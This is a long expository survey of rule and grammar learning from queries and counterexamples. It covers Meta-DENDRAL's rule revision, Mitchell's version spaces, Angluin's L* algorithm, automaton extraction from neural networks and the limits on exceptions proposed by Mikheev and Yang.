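Breiss and colleagues compared this method with several others. One asks about the word whose acceptability is most uncertain. This would rank yes-or-no questions in the same order as expected information gain if the calculations were exact and the error rate constant, but the two differ here because the program approximates the probabilities. One baseline uses random real words, and another asks the informant to judge random strings. Three hybrids choose at each step between taking a real word and asking a selected question, based on which they estimate will be more informative. One bases this estimate on past gains, another on the learner's current predictions, and the third on a mixture of the two.

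The main test was an invented language, loosely based on vowel patterns common in African languages. It has four vowels in two classes, and vowels in adjacent syllables must belong to the same class. A fifth vowel, *a*, belongs to neither class and can stand between vowels from different classes. Breiss and colleagues also generated other languages by randomly choosing 16 of the 512 prohibitions to apply. There are about 2^99 ways to choose those 16, so even ideal questions, each halving the possibilities, would take about 100 answers to identify the right set. Each run lasted 150 steps, though a learner can predict most words correctly before it has identified every prohibition.

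The score is the chance that the learner ranks a random acceptable test word above a random unacceptable one, averaged over all the steps of a run. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The figures below are medians across runs on the invented vowel language. For the first column, the researchers tuned the program's settings on the randomly generated languages. For the second, they tuned them on the vowel language itself, so those scores are an optimistic upper bound.

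| Source of the next example | Settings from other languages | Settings from the same language |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, using predictions | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| Hybrid, using past gains | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Hybrid, using both | 0.969 | 0.977 |
| Expected information gain | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| Most uncertain answer | 0.964 | 0.968 |
| Random real words | 0.947 | 0.932 |
| Random strings | 0.940 | 0.958 |

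Every method that chooses its questions beat both baselines. With settings from other languages, the best hybrid fell 0.027 short of a perfect score, about half the shortfall with random real words. But each method had only ten runs, and none of the improvements on this language was statistically significant. On the randomly generated languages, with nine runs, the hybrid that uses predictions significantly beat one baseline, which is random real words according to the paper's main text but random strings according to a figure caption. The abstract's claim that the method is comparable to ordinary learning from examples, and sometimes better, fits these results, but the introduction's unqualified claim that it is more efficient than both baselines is too strong.

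The successful hybrid usually started with real words and moved to asking its own questions as it learned more. This makes sense because early on, a real word rules out many prohibitions at once. Later, most real words only confirm what the learner already expects, so it learns more by asking about a carefully chosen doubtful word.

The informant in these experiments was a program that applied the rules perfectly. Although the learner could allow for mistaken answers, the experiments didn't test how well the method would cope with a tired or inconsistent speaker. They also didn't test errors that many speakers share. Assuming that every answer is equally likely to be reversed would describe those errors poorly.

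Answers to questions chosen this way are also unsuitable for estimating how often the finished grammar is wrong. The learner selects doubtful words, so its accuracy on them could be much lower than on ordinary ones. Breiss and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test words, 1,010 of them for the vowel language. A linguist working with a real speaker would also need to set aside some questions for testing.

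## Meta-DENDRAL's rule revision stage

AUTOLING usually discarded a failed rule and tried again. Meta-DENDRAL, which a group at Stanford University wrote in the 1970s, could also edit the rule. Its rules describe how molecules break apart in a laboratory instrument. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1980) describes it and the other programs of the DENDRAL project, which helped chemists work out the structure of unknown compounds. Those programs needed rules for each family of compounds, and a chemist took weeks or months to supply them, so the group wanted Meta-DENDRAL to learn them from data.

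The data come from a mass spectrometer, which bombards a compound with electrons. Many of the molecules break, and the instrument measures the masses of the charged fragments. Each peak in the resulting spectrum gives a mass and an intensity, which is how much of the compound ended up as fragments of that mass.

One of the compounds, androstan-3-one, is a steroid with a mass of 274. Its spectrum has a peak at 259, which is lower by the mass of a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens, mass 15). The likely rule is that the bond between a methyl group and the rest of the molecule breaks, and the larger piece carries the charge. The molecule has two methyl groups, and the peak would be at 259 whichever one came off.

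A program called INTSUM finds such explanations. The chemist first tells it which kinds of break to consider, for example by forbidding breaks in double bonds. INTSUM then lists every permitted break that would produce a fragment matching a peak.

### A coarse search for rules

RULEGEN, the learner, turns these explanations into general rules. It starts from the rule that any bond breaks and makes it more specific by adding one detail at a time about an atom at or near the break. The detail can be the atom's element, its number of non-hydrogen neighbours, or its number of double bonds. For example, a methyl carbon has only one non-hydrogen neighbour, so "any bond breaks" becomes the methyl rule once RULEGEN adds that the atom on the lost side has exactly one such neighbour.

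RULEGEN keeps a more specific version of a rule only if it explains fewer peaks per molecule than the previous version and still applies to at least half of the molecules. The new version must also apply to as many molecules as the previous one, unless the previous one was too general, meaning that it explained more than two peaks in some molecule or more than 1.5 per molecule on average. When no more specific version qualifies, the rule becomes a candidate.

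These conditions discourage very broad rules, but RULEGEN doesn't count false predictions, because it receives only the breaks that match a peak. With 13 spectra, for example, it cannot distinguish a rule that predicts a peak in all 13 and is right in seven from a rule that applies only to those seven.

A program counts a rule's false predictions by finding every place in every molecule where the rule applies, working out the resulting fragment, and looking for its peak. RULEGEN could do this in principle, but it would have to do it for every rule it considers, including the many it soon abandons. The starting rule alone has 12 possible refinements, and most of those can be refined further. The group therefore left the counting to RULEMOD, the verifier, which typically receives 25 to 100 rules and returns 8 to 12. The smaller set explains substantially the same data with fewer wrong predictions.

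RULEMOD can treat a missing peak as negative evidence because a spectrum is a fairly complete record of what happened to the compound. If a common break had occurred, its fragment should be in the spectrum, whereas a sentence may be missing from a text only because it has not come up yet. The inference can still fail if the peak is too faint. A matching peak is not conclusive, since a different break can produce a fragment of the same mass.

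### Scoring and editing the candidates

RULEMOD scores each candidate rule with the formula

Score = I × (P + U − 2N)

P is the number of times the rule applies and the spectrum contains a matching peak. U is the number of those times when no other rule explains the peak. N is the number of times the rule applies and the peak is missing. I is the average intensity of the matching peaks. Two of the final rules for a family of steroids had these figures:

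| Rule | I | P | U | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-2 | 5.01 | 21 | 12 | 3 | 5.01 × (21 + 12 − 6) = 135.3 |
| M-4 | 3.71 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 3.71 × (21 + 0 − 2) = 70.5 |

M-2 makes more false predictions than M-4 but scores almost twice as high, partly because its peaks are stronger and partly because no other rule explains 12 of its successes. One failure cancels two ordinary successes, or one success that only this rule explains. A rule with no unique successes therefore has a positive score as long as it fails in less than a third of the places where it applies. A rule whose successes are all unique can fail in up to half of them.

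RULEMOD uses the score in the first and last of its five steps:

1. Keep the rule with the best score, set aside the peaks it explains, and rescore the others. Repeat until every remaining score is below a threshold or no peaks are left to explain.
2. Where several rules explain many of the same peaks, look for a more general rule that can replace them without adding a false prediction.
3. Add details to each rule, one at a time, keeping a detail if it removes false predictions and loses no correct ones.
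4. Remove details, one at a time, if this adds no false predictions.
5. Repeat the selection, because the edits may have made some rules redundant.

The blocking criterion is the threshold in the selection steps, but Lindsay and colleagues don't give its value. Because RULEMOD sets aside the explained peaks, it can also drop an accurate rule that duplicates a better one.

As an example of the third step, suppose a rule predicts a break beside a certain carbon atom and fails in three molecules, all of which have an oxygen atom on that carbon. Adding the condition that the carbon has no oxygen removes all three failures. Several of the final rules contain a condition like this. RULEMOD will not add the condition, however, if the rule also succeeds in one molecule with oxygen there, even though the change would remove three errors and lose only one correct prediction.

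RULEMOD searches only near the rules it receives, so it may miss a good rule if RULEGEN generated nothing similar. RULEGEN will not generate a specific rule for a break that occurs in only six of 13 molecules, however reliable that rule would be. INTSUM can also exclude a rule before RULEGEN starts. With the chemist's settings, about a third of the total intensity in the spectrum of androstan-3-one had no explanation, so neither RULEGEN nor RULEMOD could form a rule for it. A chemist who noticed this could permit more kinds of break and run INTSUM again.

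### Results on five families of compounds

Lindsay and colleagues report results for five families. The ketoandrostanes in the table are steroids with one, two or three added oxygen atoms; androstan-3-one has one.

| Family | Spectra | Final rules | Share of total intensity explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliphatic amines | 11 | 5 | 84% |
| Estrogenic steroids | 10 | 8 | over 40% |
| Monoketoandrostanes | 13 | 8 | 42% |
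| Diketoandrostanes | 9 | 8 | 33% |
| Triketoandrostanes | 8 | 10 | 60% |

For the monoketoandrostanes, RULEGEN proposed 12 rules, which RULEMOD reduced to eight.

The amines and estrogens were trial cases whose behaviour chemists already understood. All five amine rules described known processes. Five of the eight estrogen rules matched published rules that the group had not given to the program, and the other three described breaks that the group considered plausible. This is good evidence that RULEMOD passed few wrong rules. The ketoandrostanes had no published rules to compare with.

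The group also tested whether the rules could identify a compound. A program used the rules to predict a spectrum for every possible member of the family, then ranked the members by how well their predicted spectra matched one real spectrum. For nine diketoandrostanes, the correct structure came first three times and had a median rank of 4 out of 55, compared with an average of 28 for random ranking. For eight triketoandrostanes, its rank ranged from 3 to 20 out of 165, compared with a random average of 83.

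These numbers of compounds match the numbers of spectra used to derive the rules, so the group apparently tested the rules on the same spectra. The ranking still tested them in one respect, because most of the competing structures were new to the program, but it doesn't show how well the rules would work on a new compound's spectrum. Eight spectra are also few for a family of 165. Even if a rule had passed eight independent tests without a failure, the formula for error-free tests would only put its error rate below about 31%, with 95% confidence.

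The monoketoandrostane rules did much worse. They ranked the correct structure first for two of the compounds, but anywhere from second place to last place for the others. Lindsay and colleagues explain that the rules seldom included the added oxygen and often predicted the same fragments for every compound. The methyl rule, for example, held for all 13 spectra, so it could not distinguish the compounds. Both RULEGEN and RULEMOD favour rules that explain many spectra, and neither tests whether a rule distinguishes between compounds.

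Once the spectra were available, a chemist could set up a run in less than an hour, but interpreting the results and adjusting the program's settings could take weeks.

### Keeping every consistent rule

Tom Mitchell, who also worked on the DENDRAL project, found a way to avoid repairing rules. His method, described in *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), keeps every rule consistent with the examples so far. This set is called the *version space*, and each new example removes the rules that conflict with it.

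Suppose each rule says that a bond breaks next to a certain kind of atom. The rule can specify the atom's element, its number of neighbours and whether it is in a ring, or leave any of these open. The learner receives four examples:

1. A bond breaks next to a carbon with three neighbours, in a ring. Each of the three details may or may not matter, so eight rules are consistent.
2. A bond does not break next to a carbon with two neighbours, in a ring. The number of neighbours must matter, which leaves four rules.
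3. A bond breaks next to a nitrogen with three neighbours, in a ring. The element does not matter, which leaves two rules.
4. A bond does not break next to a carbon with three neighbours, outside a ring. The only remaining rule is that the bond breaks next to any atom in a ring with three neighbours.

A learner that chose "any atom with three neighbours" after the third example would have to repair its rule after the fourth, whereas the version-space learner already has the correct alternative.

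Realistic version spaces are too large to list, so Mitchell stored only their boundaries. The set S contains the most specific consistent rules and the set G the most general. Every other consistent rule lies between a member of S and a member of G. When S and G become equal, further examples will not change the result. This gives the learner a stopping test, which Gold's learner lacks. The boundaries also help the learner choose which new cases to test. If every rule in the version space classifies a case the same way, the learner can skip it, which matters when each answer requires an expensive experiment.

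This stopping signal is reliable only if the examples are correct and the learner can express the correct rule. A single wrong example can permanently remove the correct rule, and *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a textbook section, warns that the version space can easily end up empty. Meta-DENDRAL's score tolerates some failures, whereas a strict version space would have eliminated M-2 at the first of its three. *Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) later extended the approach to inconsistent data by intersecting separate version spaces instead of eliminating candidates one example at a time.

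### Version spaces for grammars

Kurt VanLehn and William Ball studied how people learn arithmetic procedures, and wanted to calculate every procedure consistent with a series of examples. Some representations of these procedures have the same structure as *context-free grammars*, in which each rule rewrites a single symbol regardless of what surrounds it. In *A Version Space Approach to Learning Context-Free Grammars* (1987), they therefore tried to build a version space of grammars.

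The full version space is always infinite, because the learner can take any grammar that fits the sample and add a rule that generates one unseen string, and the new grammar will also fit. It can also duplicate rules under new symbol names without changing the language. Storing only the boundaries, S and G, doesn't help because they are infinite too. No algorithm can always decide whether one context-free grammar generates every string that another does, so a program cannot reliably sort grammars from specific to general.

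VanLehn and Ball dealt with the first problem by considering only *reduced* grammars, which no longer fit the sample if the learner deletes any rule. (Horning's "reduced" was a weaker condition that did not depend on the sample.) They also excluded rules that produce nothing or only replace one symbol with another. They proved that only finitely many of the remaining grammars fit any finite sample.

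For the second problem, they compared structures instead of languages. Their program draws every permitted tree structure for each accepted string, with the branching points unlabelled, then labels those points to obtain grammars. When two grammars come from the same trees, the program treats one as more general if it merges labels that the other keeps separate. This comparison is easy to compute and never ranks two grammars in the wrong order, but the resulting version space includes some grammars that are not reduced.

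One example is a small language of computer commands. After accepting "delete all-of-them", the program has four grammars in G. One uses the single label S for everything, so it generates every sequence of the two words. When the program is given "all-of-them delete" as an incorrect command, it splits the label, replacing this grammar with two narrower ones. Each requires a particular word at one end of the command.

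Negative examples shrink this version space, but positive ones usually enlarge it, because there are often several ways to extend a grammar to cover a new string. The program must therefore keep all the earlier strings and check the new grammars against the negative ones, and it can no longer use Mitchell's stopping signal.

After seven strings, four of them valid commands, G contained 2,580 grammars, and the seventh string alone had taken more than five and a half hours to process. When VanLehn and Ball set the program to prefer grammars with the fewest labels, G fell to 55 grammars and the seventh string took about 19 seconds. One of those 55 allows "delete" or "print" followed by any number of objects, so it also generates "print it all-of-them", which the sample had not ruled out.

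VanLehn and Ball report that Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour disproved the conjecture that, after enough examples, every grammar in the version space would generate the correct language.

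## Angluin's L* and the search for counterexamples

VanLehn and Ball's program had to work with whatever strings people gave it, and it could not detect when it had enough. In the same year, 1987, Dana Angluin of Yale University published a learner called L*, which chooses its own strings and can detect when it has finished. It asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a *membership question*, it asks whether a particular string is in the language. In an *equivalence question*, it asks whether a proposed description of the whole language is correct. If the description is wrong, the teacher has to supply a counterexample.

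AUTOLING's test sentences were membership questions. An equivalence question is much harder to answer, because the teacher has to compare two sets of strings that may both be infinite.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) illustrates these questions with poker. The learner wants a rule for when one hand beats another, and conjectures that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could reply with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which the rule wrongly counts as a win. It could also reply with a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand, a win that the rule misses because neither hand has a pair. So a counterexample can show that a rule is too broad or too narrow. The learner has to succeed whichever counterexample the teacher picks.

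L* learns *regular languages*, the languages that a deterministic finite automaton can recognise. Such an automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one letter at a time. Its current state and the next letter determine its next state. The automaton accepts a string if it finishes reading in an accepting state. Two states are enough to track whether a string contains an even or odd number of a's. No finite automaton can recognise brackets nested to any depth, because it would need a new state for every level.

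### A run with three states

Suppose the target language contains every string of a's and b's in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. The empty string, b and aaa are in the language, but a and abba are not.

The learner records the teacher's answers in a table. Each row stands for a string, and each column for an ending that the learner attaches to it. If two strings have different rows, some ending puts one in the language but not the other, so the strings must lead to different states.

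At first the only ending is the empty one. The learner asks about the empty string, which is in the language, and then about each one-letter string. Unlike the empty string, *a* is not in the language, so it needs its own state, state 2. The learner then asks about *aa* and *ab*, the one-letter extensions of *a*. Neither is in the language, so both match state 2.

| String | In the language? | State |
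|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | 1 |
| a | no | 2 |
| b | yes | 1 |
| aa | no | 2 |
| ab | no | 2 |

Every extension now matches an existing state, so the learner can build its first conjecture. The automaton starts in state 1, which is accepting, and stays there while it reads b's. The first a takes it to state 2, where it remains. It accepts exactly the strings with no a's. The learner asks whether this automaton is correct, and the teacher replies with the counterexample aaa.

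The learner now has to find the error in its conjecture. The automaton reaches the same state after reading aa as after reading a. This would be correct only if adding the same ending to both strings always gave two strings that were both in the language or both outside it. But adding a to aa gives aaa, which is in the language, while adding a to a gives aa, which is not. The learner therefore adds a third state for aa and a second ending, a.

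| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by a | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | 1 |
| a | no | no | 2 |
| aa | no | yes | 3 |
| b | yes | no | 1 |
| ab | no | no | 2 |
| aaa | yes | no | 1 |
| aab | no | yes | 3 |

In the new automaton, each a moves to the next state, with state 3 leading back to state 1, and each b leaves the state unchanged. The teacher confirms that this automaton is correct. The learner has asked ten membership questions and two equivalence questions.

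This way of using a counterexample comes from *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes. The learner finds the faulty step in a long counterexample by binary search, so 1,000 letters take about ten membership questions. Angluin's original version instead adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the table as rows. One counterexample can also refute several conjectures in a row. In the notes' example, the number of b's must leave a remainder of three when divided by four, and bbb refutes the first two conjectures.

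### Why L* finishes

The learner creates a new state only when it has evidence that two strings behave differently, so its conjecture never has more states than the smallest correct automaton, which has m states. Each counterexample adds at least one state. The learner therefore needs at most m equivalence questions, counting the one that succeeds.

The lecture notes also bound the number of membership questions. With k letters in the alphabet and counterexamples of at most n letters, the learner needs at most m²(1+k) questions to fill the table and about m log₂ n to analyse the counterexamples. For the run above, the bound is 27 plus about five.

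In Pinker's example of seven words and seven states, Gold's learner had more than 10^100 candidate grammars to consider. For a deterministic automaton of that size, L* needs at most seven conjectures and 49 × 8 = 392 questions to fill the table, plus a few more for each counterexample.

However, the teacher does much of the searching. Angluin considers languages that contain a single string of n binary digits, like a password. A learner that can propose only languages of this type could need 2^n − 1 questions, or 1,023 for a ten-digit password, even if it can also ask membership questions. L* would instead begin by proposing an automaton that accepts nothing. The only counterexample is the password, so the teacher has to reveal it, and a teacher who didn't already know it would have to search for it.

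### Random strings in place of the equivalence question

Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect even an expert to answer equivalence questions correctly. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) leaves these questions out because its teacher is a non-expert user, who can't be expected to judge whether a complete formal specification captures what they want. The user can say whether a particular sequence of events satisfies the specification they have in mind, and can give hints in ordinary language.

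Angluin's substitute is to test each conjecture on random strings with correct labels. If the conjecture gets one wrong, that string serves as the counterexample. If it gets them all right, the learner accepts it. Knobe and Knobe had used random tests in a grammar learner in 1976, and Angluin worked out how many strings the tests need. For the i-th conjecture, the number is

q_i = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2), rounded up.

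Here ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate and δ is the risk of accepting an automaton with a higher one. With both at 5%, the calculations are:

- First conjecture: 20 × (2.996 + 0.693) = 73.8, so 74 strings.
- Tenth conjecture: 20 × (2.996 + 6.931) = 198.5, so 199 strings.

The sample grows because each new conjecture is another chance to accept a wrong rule, as with AUTOLING's retries. If the learner made ten conjectures, each wrong on 5% of strings, and gave each only the 59 tests that are enough for a single rule, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 39%.

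Angluin's formula divides the 5% risk among the conjectures. It allots half to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5% however many conjectures the learner makes. A conjecture with an error rate of at least ε passes q_i tests with probability at most (1−ε)^q_i. This is no more than e^(−ε × q_i), which the formula keeps at or below δ/2^i. Each halving of the permitted risk requires only (ln 2)/ε more strings, about 14 in this case.

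In the run above, random testing would have worked well. If the strings have ten letters, with a and b equally likely, the first conjecture misclassifies about a third of them, and 74 tests would almost certainly find a counterexample.

The guarantee still allows the learner to accept an automaton that is wrong about the password, the only string in the language. Suppose the learner uses random ten-digit strings to test an automaton that accepts nothing. This automaton is wrong about one string in 1,024, far below the 5% limit, and has about a 93% chance of passing all 74 tests. Setting ε to 0.05% would put its error above the limit, but the first sample would then need 7,378 strings, about seven times as many as there are possible passwords.

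Angluin's method guarantees that the accepted automaton is *probably approximately correct*, a criterion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Approximately" means that the automaton may misclassify a small share of randomly drawn strings, so it can be wrong about every string of some rare type.

*Learning Tree Automata with Term Rewriting* (2026) extends L* to automata that read tree-shaped structures, but it departs from Angluin's procedure when the teacher is a computer program or a language model. In those cases, the learner replaces each equivalence question with a large number of membership questions. The researchers chose that number by experiment, so that it usually gave correct answers on the automata in their evaluation. This is sensible for an evaluation, but it gives no assurance about other automata, and the researchers acknowledge that the approximate version can return the wrong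 automaton.

Sampling lets the learner work with targets that no finite automaton fits exactly. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) points out that the learner might then make conjectures forever, and sets a maximum number of rounds.

### Neural networks that had passed their tests

The teacher in L* can also be a machine whose behaviour people want to understand. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used trained neural networks as teachers. A recurrent network reads a string one letter at a time and updates its state vector, a long list of numbers, after each letter. It then classifies the string as acceptable or not, so membership questions are easy to answer by running the network on the string.

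For equivalence questions, they built a second approximation of the network by sorting its state vectors into a small number of groups and treating each group as one state. A program then compares this approximation with the automaton that L* has proposed. Where the two disagree about a string, the program runs the network on it:

- If the network disagrees with the L* automaton, the string is a counterexample, and L* revises its automaton.
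- If the network agrees with the L* automaton, the grouping was too coarse, and the program splits a group.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. But the L* automaton and the grouped approximation can match each other while both differ from the network. This happened at least once, when the program accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

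The method worked well on small languages. The researchers trained networks on 54 randomly generated regular languages, and in 36 cases the program recovered exactly the language the network was meant to learn.

They also trained two networks on strings of letters and balanced brackets, and compared their directed search with random sampling, allowing 400 seconds for each. With each counterexample, L* learned to handle one more level of nesting. Both automata reached a depth of eight with the directed search, but only two and three with random sampling, because deeply nested brackets rarely occur in random strings. The automata from the directed search agreed with the networks on 99.98% of their training strings, compared with 87% and 94% for those from random sampling.

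The search also found mistakes by the networks themselves. One network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly but accepted a string with unbalanced brackets.

The researchers also trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The program found that the network accepted three strings with no @ sign, "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", taking under four seconds to find each. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

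Because the network made no errors on the test set, the 3/n shortcut puts its error rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, but only for strings generated the same way. Half the test strings were valid addresses, and the rest were valid addresses with a few random changes. The search tried strings chosen to expose disagreements, so it could quickly find errors that were rare or absent in the test distribution, but it does not measure how often the network would make them in use.

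The method showed that the email network was wrong, but it couldn't describe well what the network had learned. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the network's training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could represent the network's behaviour. They report that such failures were common among networks with perfect training and test scores.

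Most language models now use transformers instead of recurrent networks. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that a certain class of transformers is equivalent to recurrent networks with a particular structure. It then approximates those networks with weighted automata, which assign each string a number instead of a yes or no.

### Teachers that answer wrongly

L* treats every answer as true. Suppose the teacher in the three-state example always wrongly says that b is not in the language, but answers every other question correctly. The smallest automaton that fits these answers has five states, because it must treat b as an exception and still handle longer strings correctly. A single consistent error about a ten-letter string would instead raise the number to 14. In either case, L* would eventually find the larger automaton and the teacher would confirm it, so the guarantee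 would hold for the teacher's mistaken version of the language.

Human informants make such errors, and so do language models. A model can answer membership questions about a task that someone has described in words, which spares that person from answering hundreds of them. *L*LM* (2024) lets the model answer "unsure" as well as yes or no. L* cannot use that answer, so the paper's version of L* counts "unsure" as no. A model that is unsure about many valid strings will therefore lead L* to an automaton that wrongly rejects them.

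*Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) offers a way to use partial knowledge when several languages may be acceptable as the target. The teacher answers yes only if all of them contain the string, and no only if none does. Otherwise, it can still state that any acceptable language containing one string must also contain another. For example, an engineer may not have decided whether a machine's log may contain two warnings, but may be sure that if it can, the same log with one warning is also fine. This relation can also serve as a counterexample, because it rules out any automaton that accepts the log with two warnings but rejects the one with a single warning.

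*CEDAR* (2026) checks equivalence by executing plans in the environment. A language model answers membership questions about which sequences of events would carry out an instruction, and the learner builds an automaton from the answers. If the model answers a repeated question inconsistently, the program reconciles the answers. Repetition can't catch an error that the model makes every time, so the system also executes the plan. If the automaton reaches an accepting state but the environment does not satisfy the goal, the sequence of events becomes a counterexample.

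The learner stops once execution succeeds without producing a counterexample within a set budget. Each plan follows a shortest path through the automaton to an accepting state, so a successful execution tests that path and gives little evidence about the others. An automaton could pass this test and still accept many sequences that would fail.

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, reversed the roles. Their learner is a language model that proposes regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the same languages as finite automata. The teacher is a conventional program that has access to the target and can check exactly whether a proposal matches it. If it doesn't, the teacher builds an automaton for the strings on which the two differ and draws counterexamples from it. It can also combine similar counterexamples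 into a single pattern, such as S[0-9]#run, which stands for ten strings, including S2#run and S8#run.

Before a proposal reaches the teacher, a separate loop checks that its syntax is valid and that it classifies all the earlier counterexamples correctly. If it fails either check, the model receives the failures and tries again, up to a limit. Liu and colleagues added this step because models often returned expressions that contradicted examples in their prompt. The model also receives its previous explanation along with the new counterexamples, and has to work out what was wrong with its reasoning.

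Compared with standard prompting without counterexamples, success on the hardest tasks rose from 3.2% to 38.1% in one collection and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. The gains come from the whole procedure, not from the counterexamples alone. Since this teacher has access to the target, it could also answer membership questions. L* would then be certain to succeed in principle, but its result would be an automaton, which might be much harder to read.

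People seldom have an exact description of the target to check against, or they would not need to learn it. Liu and colleagues note that a teacher could instead use test cases or known constraints. Such a teacher could still supply counterexamples, but failing to find one would not prove that the expression was correct.

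## How many exceptions a word-formation rule may have

L* rejects a conjecture after a single counterexample, but a learner of English word forms cannot be that strict. The rule "add -ed to make the past tense" fails for "go", "sing" and more than a hundred other common verbs, yet a learner that rejected the rule could not form the past tense of a new verb such as "google". The verifier needs a limit on exceptions that works even when the learner knows only a few words.

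### A cautious estimate of accuracy

Mikheev (1997), in *Automatic Rule Induction for Unknown-Word Guessing*, limited how many exceptions a rule could have when guessing the word class of words missing from a computer's dictionary. Taggers, which label each word in a text as a noun, verb and so on, need these guesses. His learner forms rules by comparing pairs of dictionary words. From "book" and "booked", it forms the rule that if removing -ed leaves a word that can be a noun or verb, the full word can be an adjective, past tense or past participle. It also forms cruder rules from endings alone.

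The verifier tries each rule on every dictionary word that it fits. A guess succeeds if it gives exactly the classes listed in the dictionary. The share of successes is unreliable for rare patterns, since a rule that has succeeded in its only trial scores 100%. Mikheev therefore used a *lower confidence limit*, a pessimistic estimate that rises towards the observed share as evidence accumulates:

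p* = (x + 0.5) / (n + 1)

L = p* − t × √(p*(1 − p*) / n)

Here x is the number of successes and n the number of trials. The small additions in p* keep it from being exactly 0 or 1. The square root estimates the sampling error, and t, a multiplier from a standard statistical table, is larger for small samples. Mikheev chose 90% confidence, which leaves a 5% risk on each side.

| Rule's record | p* | Margin subtracted | L |
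|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right out of 5 | 0.917 | 2.132 × 0.124 = 0.264 | 0.653 |
| 95 right out of 100 | 0.946 | 1.660 × 0.023 = 0.038 | 0.908 |

The rule with five known failures scores far higher than the rule with none. The formula still gives the smaller sample a generous score. By the earlier calculation for error-free tests, five successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that a rule is right at least 55% of the time.

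Mikheev adjusted the score for affix length, because a long affix is less likely than a short one to predict a word class by coincidence. He divided the margin by 1 + log₁₀ of the affix's length in letters. If "-o" and "-fulness" were each right five times out of five, "-o" would keep its score of 0.65 and "-fulness" would rise to 0.77.

The blocking criterion is a threshold on this score. The best thresholds were between 0.70 and 0.80. Higher ones made the guesses more complete but left more words without any guess. At 0.75, 3,614 rules passed. The program then merged rejected rules that had the same conditions but predicted different classes, so that more would pass. For example, one rule might predict that "un-" plus a past-tense verb gives an adjective, and another that it gives a participle. The merged rule predicts that the word can be either. This prediction is less specific, so the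 merged rule scores higher. Merging raised the number of passing rules to 4,782.

Mikheev tested the rules on words that he had removed from two taggers' dictionaries. With one tagger, the error rate on these words fell from 17.9% with an existing set of guessing rules to 12.4% with his. With the other, it fell from 14.7% to 11.3%. He had also used some of the test words to choose the threshold, though tuning a single setting leaves little room for overfitting. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the confidence limit, because his learner also had a larger dictionary and proposed more rules than the learners he compared it with, and he reports no run that scored rules by their plain share of successes instead.

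The verifier accepted some rules that no linguist would write, such as one that adds "st" to the front of a plural noun to form another plural noun, as with "oats" and "stoats". This rule passed because it predicts well, and the verifier tests only prediction.

A more serious weakness is that Mikheev counted each word as often as it occurred in a large collection of texts. Suppose a rule fits three words, one of which occurs 98 times and the others once each. If the rule is right about all three, it scores 0.98, as if it had passed 100 independent trials. But 98 uses of one word are little evidence about other words with the same ending.

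Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, adapted the limit to rank rules instead of blocking them. Their learner compares verbs that change in the same way and builds rules from what the verbs have in common. Many of these rules overlap, since some apply to most verbs and others only to verbs with a particular sound pattern. Each rule has a confidence score based on how well it works for the verbs in the vocabulary. For an invented verb such as "gling", one rule produces "glinged" and another "glung", and the scores predict how acceptable each form will sound.

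Albright and Hayes had tested an earlier version of their model against speakers' intuitions in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*. In 2003 they argued that models without rules, which compare a new verb with remembered ones, could not account for the English past tense. A later reply, *The English past tense*, reports that Royal Skousen's model, which is of this kind, performs as well as theirs. A good match with speakers' judgements is therefore weak evidence that speakers use rules.

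### A limit based on search time

Charles Yang, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a different limit to describe how children learn. Yang explains in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle* that a rule over N words is *productive*, meaning that the learner extends it to new words, if it has at most N / ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. Otherwise the learner memorises each word separately. Each word counts once, however often the learner hears it, and there is no threshold to tune.

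The formula comes from comparing two ways of finding a word's form:

1. Without a rule, the learner searches a list of all N words, most frequent first. The word in position r takes r steps to find.
2. With a rule, the learner searches a list of the exceptions first and applies the rule only at the end of it. An exception in position r takes r steps, and every regular word takes e steps.
3. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, by which the second most frequent word is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. The average search through N words then takes N / H_N steps, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.
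4. The learner adopts the rule if it is faster on average, which means that (e/N) × (e/H_e) + (1 − e/N) × e is less than N / H_N.
5. For large N, H_N is close to ln N, and the break-even point is close to e = N / ln N.

*Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022) calls the principle in its purest form a conjecture that children choose the faster option, and distinguishes this from the approximation in the last step. The table gives the limit on exceptions with and without that approximation.

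| Words (N) | N / ln N | Exceptions allowed | As a share of N | Allowed if the times are compared exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 4 | 40% | 4 |
| 100 | 21.7 | 21 | 21% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 144.8 | 144 | 14.4% | 152 |

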